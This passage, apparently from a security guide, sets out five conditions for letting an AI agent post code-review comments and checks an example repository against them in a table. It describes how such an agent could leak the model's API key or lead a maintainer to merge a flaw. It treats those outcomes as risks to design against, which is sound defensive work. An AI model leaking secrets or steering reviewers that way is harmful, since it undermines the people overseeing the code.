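1. The program that posts the comment treats it purely as text, and no later program or agent acts on it.
2. The account that posts it can't give an approval that counts towards merging, and nothing it posts starts another program.
3. A person reviews every change as thoroughly as if the comment did not exist. This includes any fix that the comment suggests, and a favourable, failed or missing AI review never replaces the person's review.
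4. The agent cannot reach any secret or private information.
5. A program outside the model restricts the comment to wording that cannot accuse anyone or direct readers to do something harmful.

The example repository does not meet all of these. Suppose it has no merge bot, comment commands or other agents, and its posting step handles the comment correctly.

| Condition | In the example repository | What the owner should change |
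|---|---|---|
| No program acts on the text | Met | Nothing, but check again when adding a workflow or bot |
| No approval or trigger | Met for comments | Check what reacts to labels, since a real token that can comment may also add them |
| Independent review by a person | Not guaranteed | Keep the AI's comment hidden until a maintainer has submitted a review |
| No secret within reach | Not met, because the agent can read the model key | Move the key to a separate forwarding program |
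| Restricted wording | Not met, because the agent writes freely | Take the workflow token away from the agent and let a separate job post findings from a fixed list |

As the repository is currently set up, an automated comment can publish the model's API key or lead a maintainer to merge a flaw they would otherwise have caught.

The separate posting job also limits the number of comments. It posts one comment per review, which means at most 10 a day in this project, whereas an agent that holds the workflow token can post many in a single run.

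Independent review is the hardest condition to guarantee. A workflow can withhold the AI's comment until a maintainer has submitted a review, so the comment can't influence that review. But this loses much of the time the AI might have saved, and it can't make the maintainer read the code carefully. The delay is probably worthwhile for changes to sensitive code, such as login checks or release scripts. For a spelling correction, most projects can reasonably let the maintainer read the AI's comment first.
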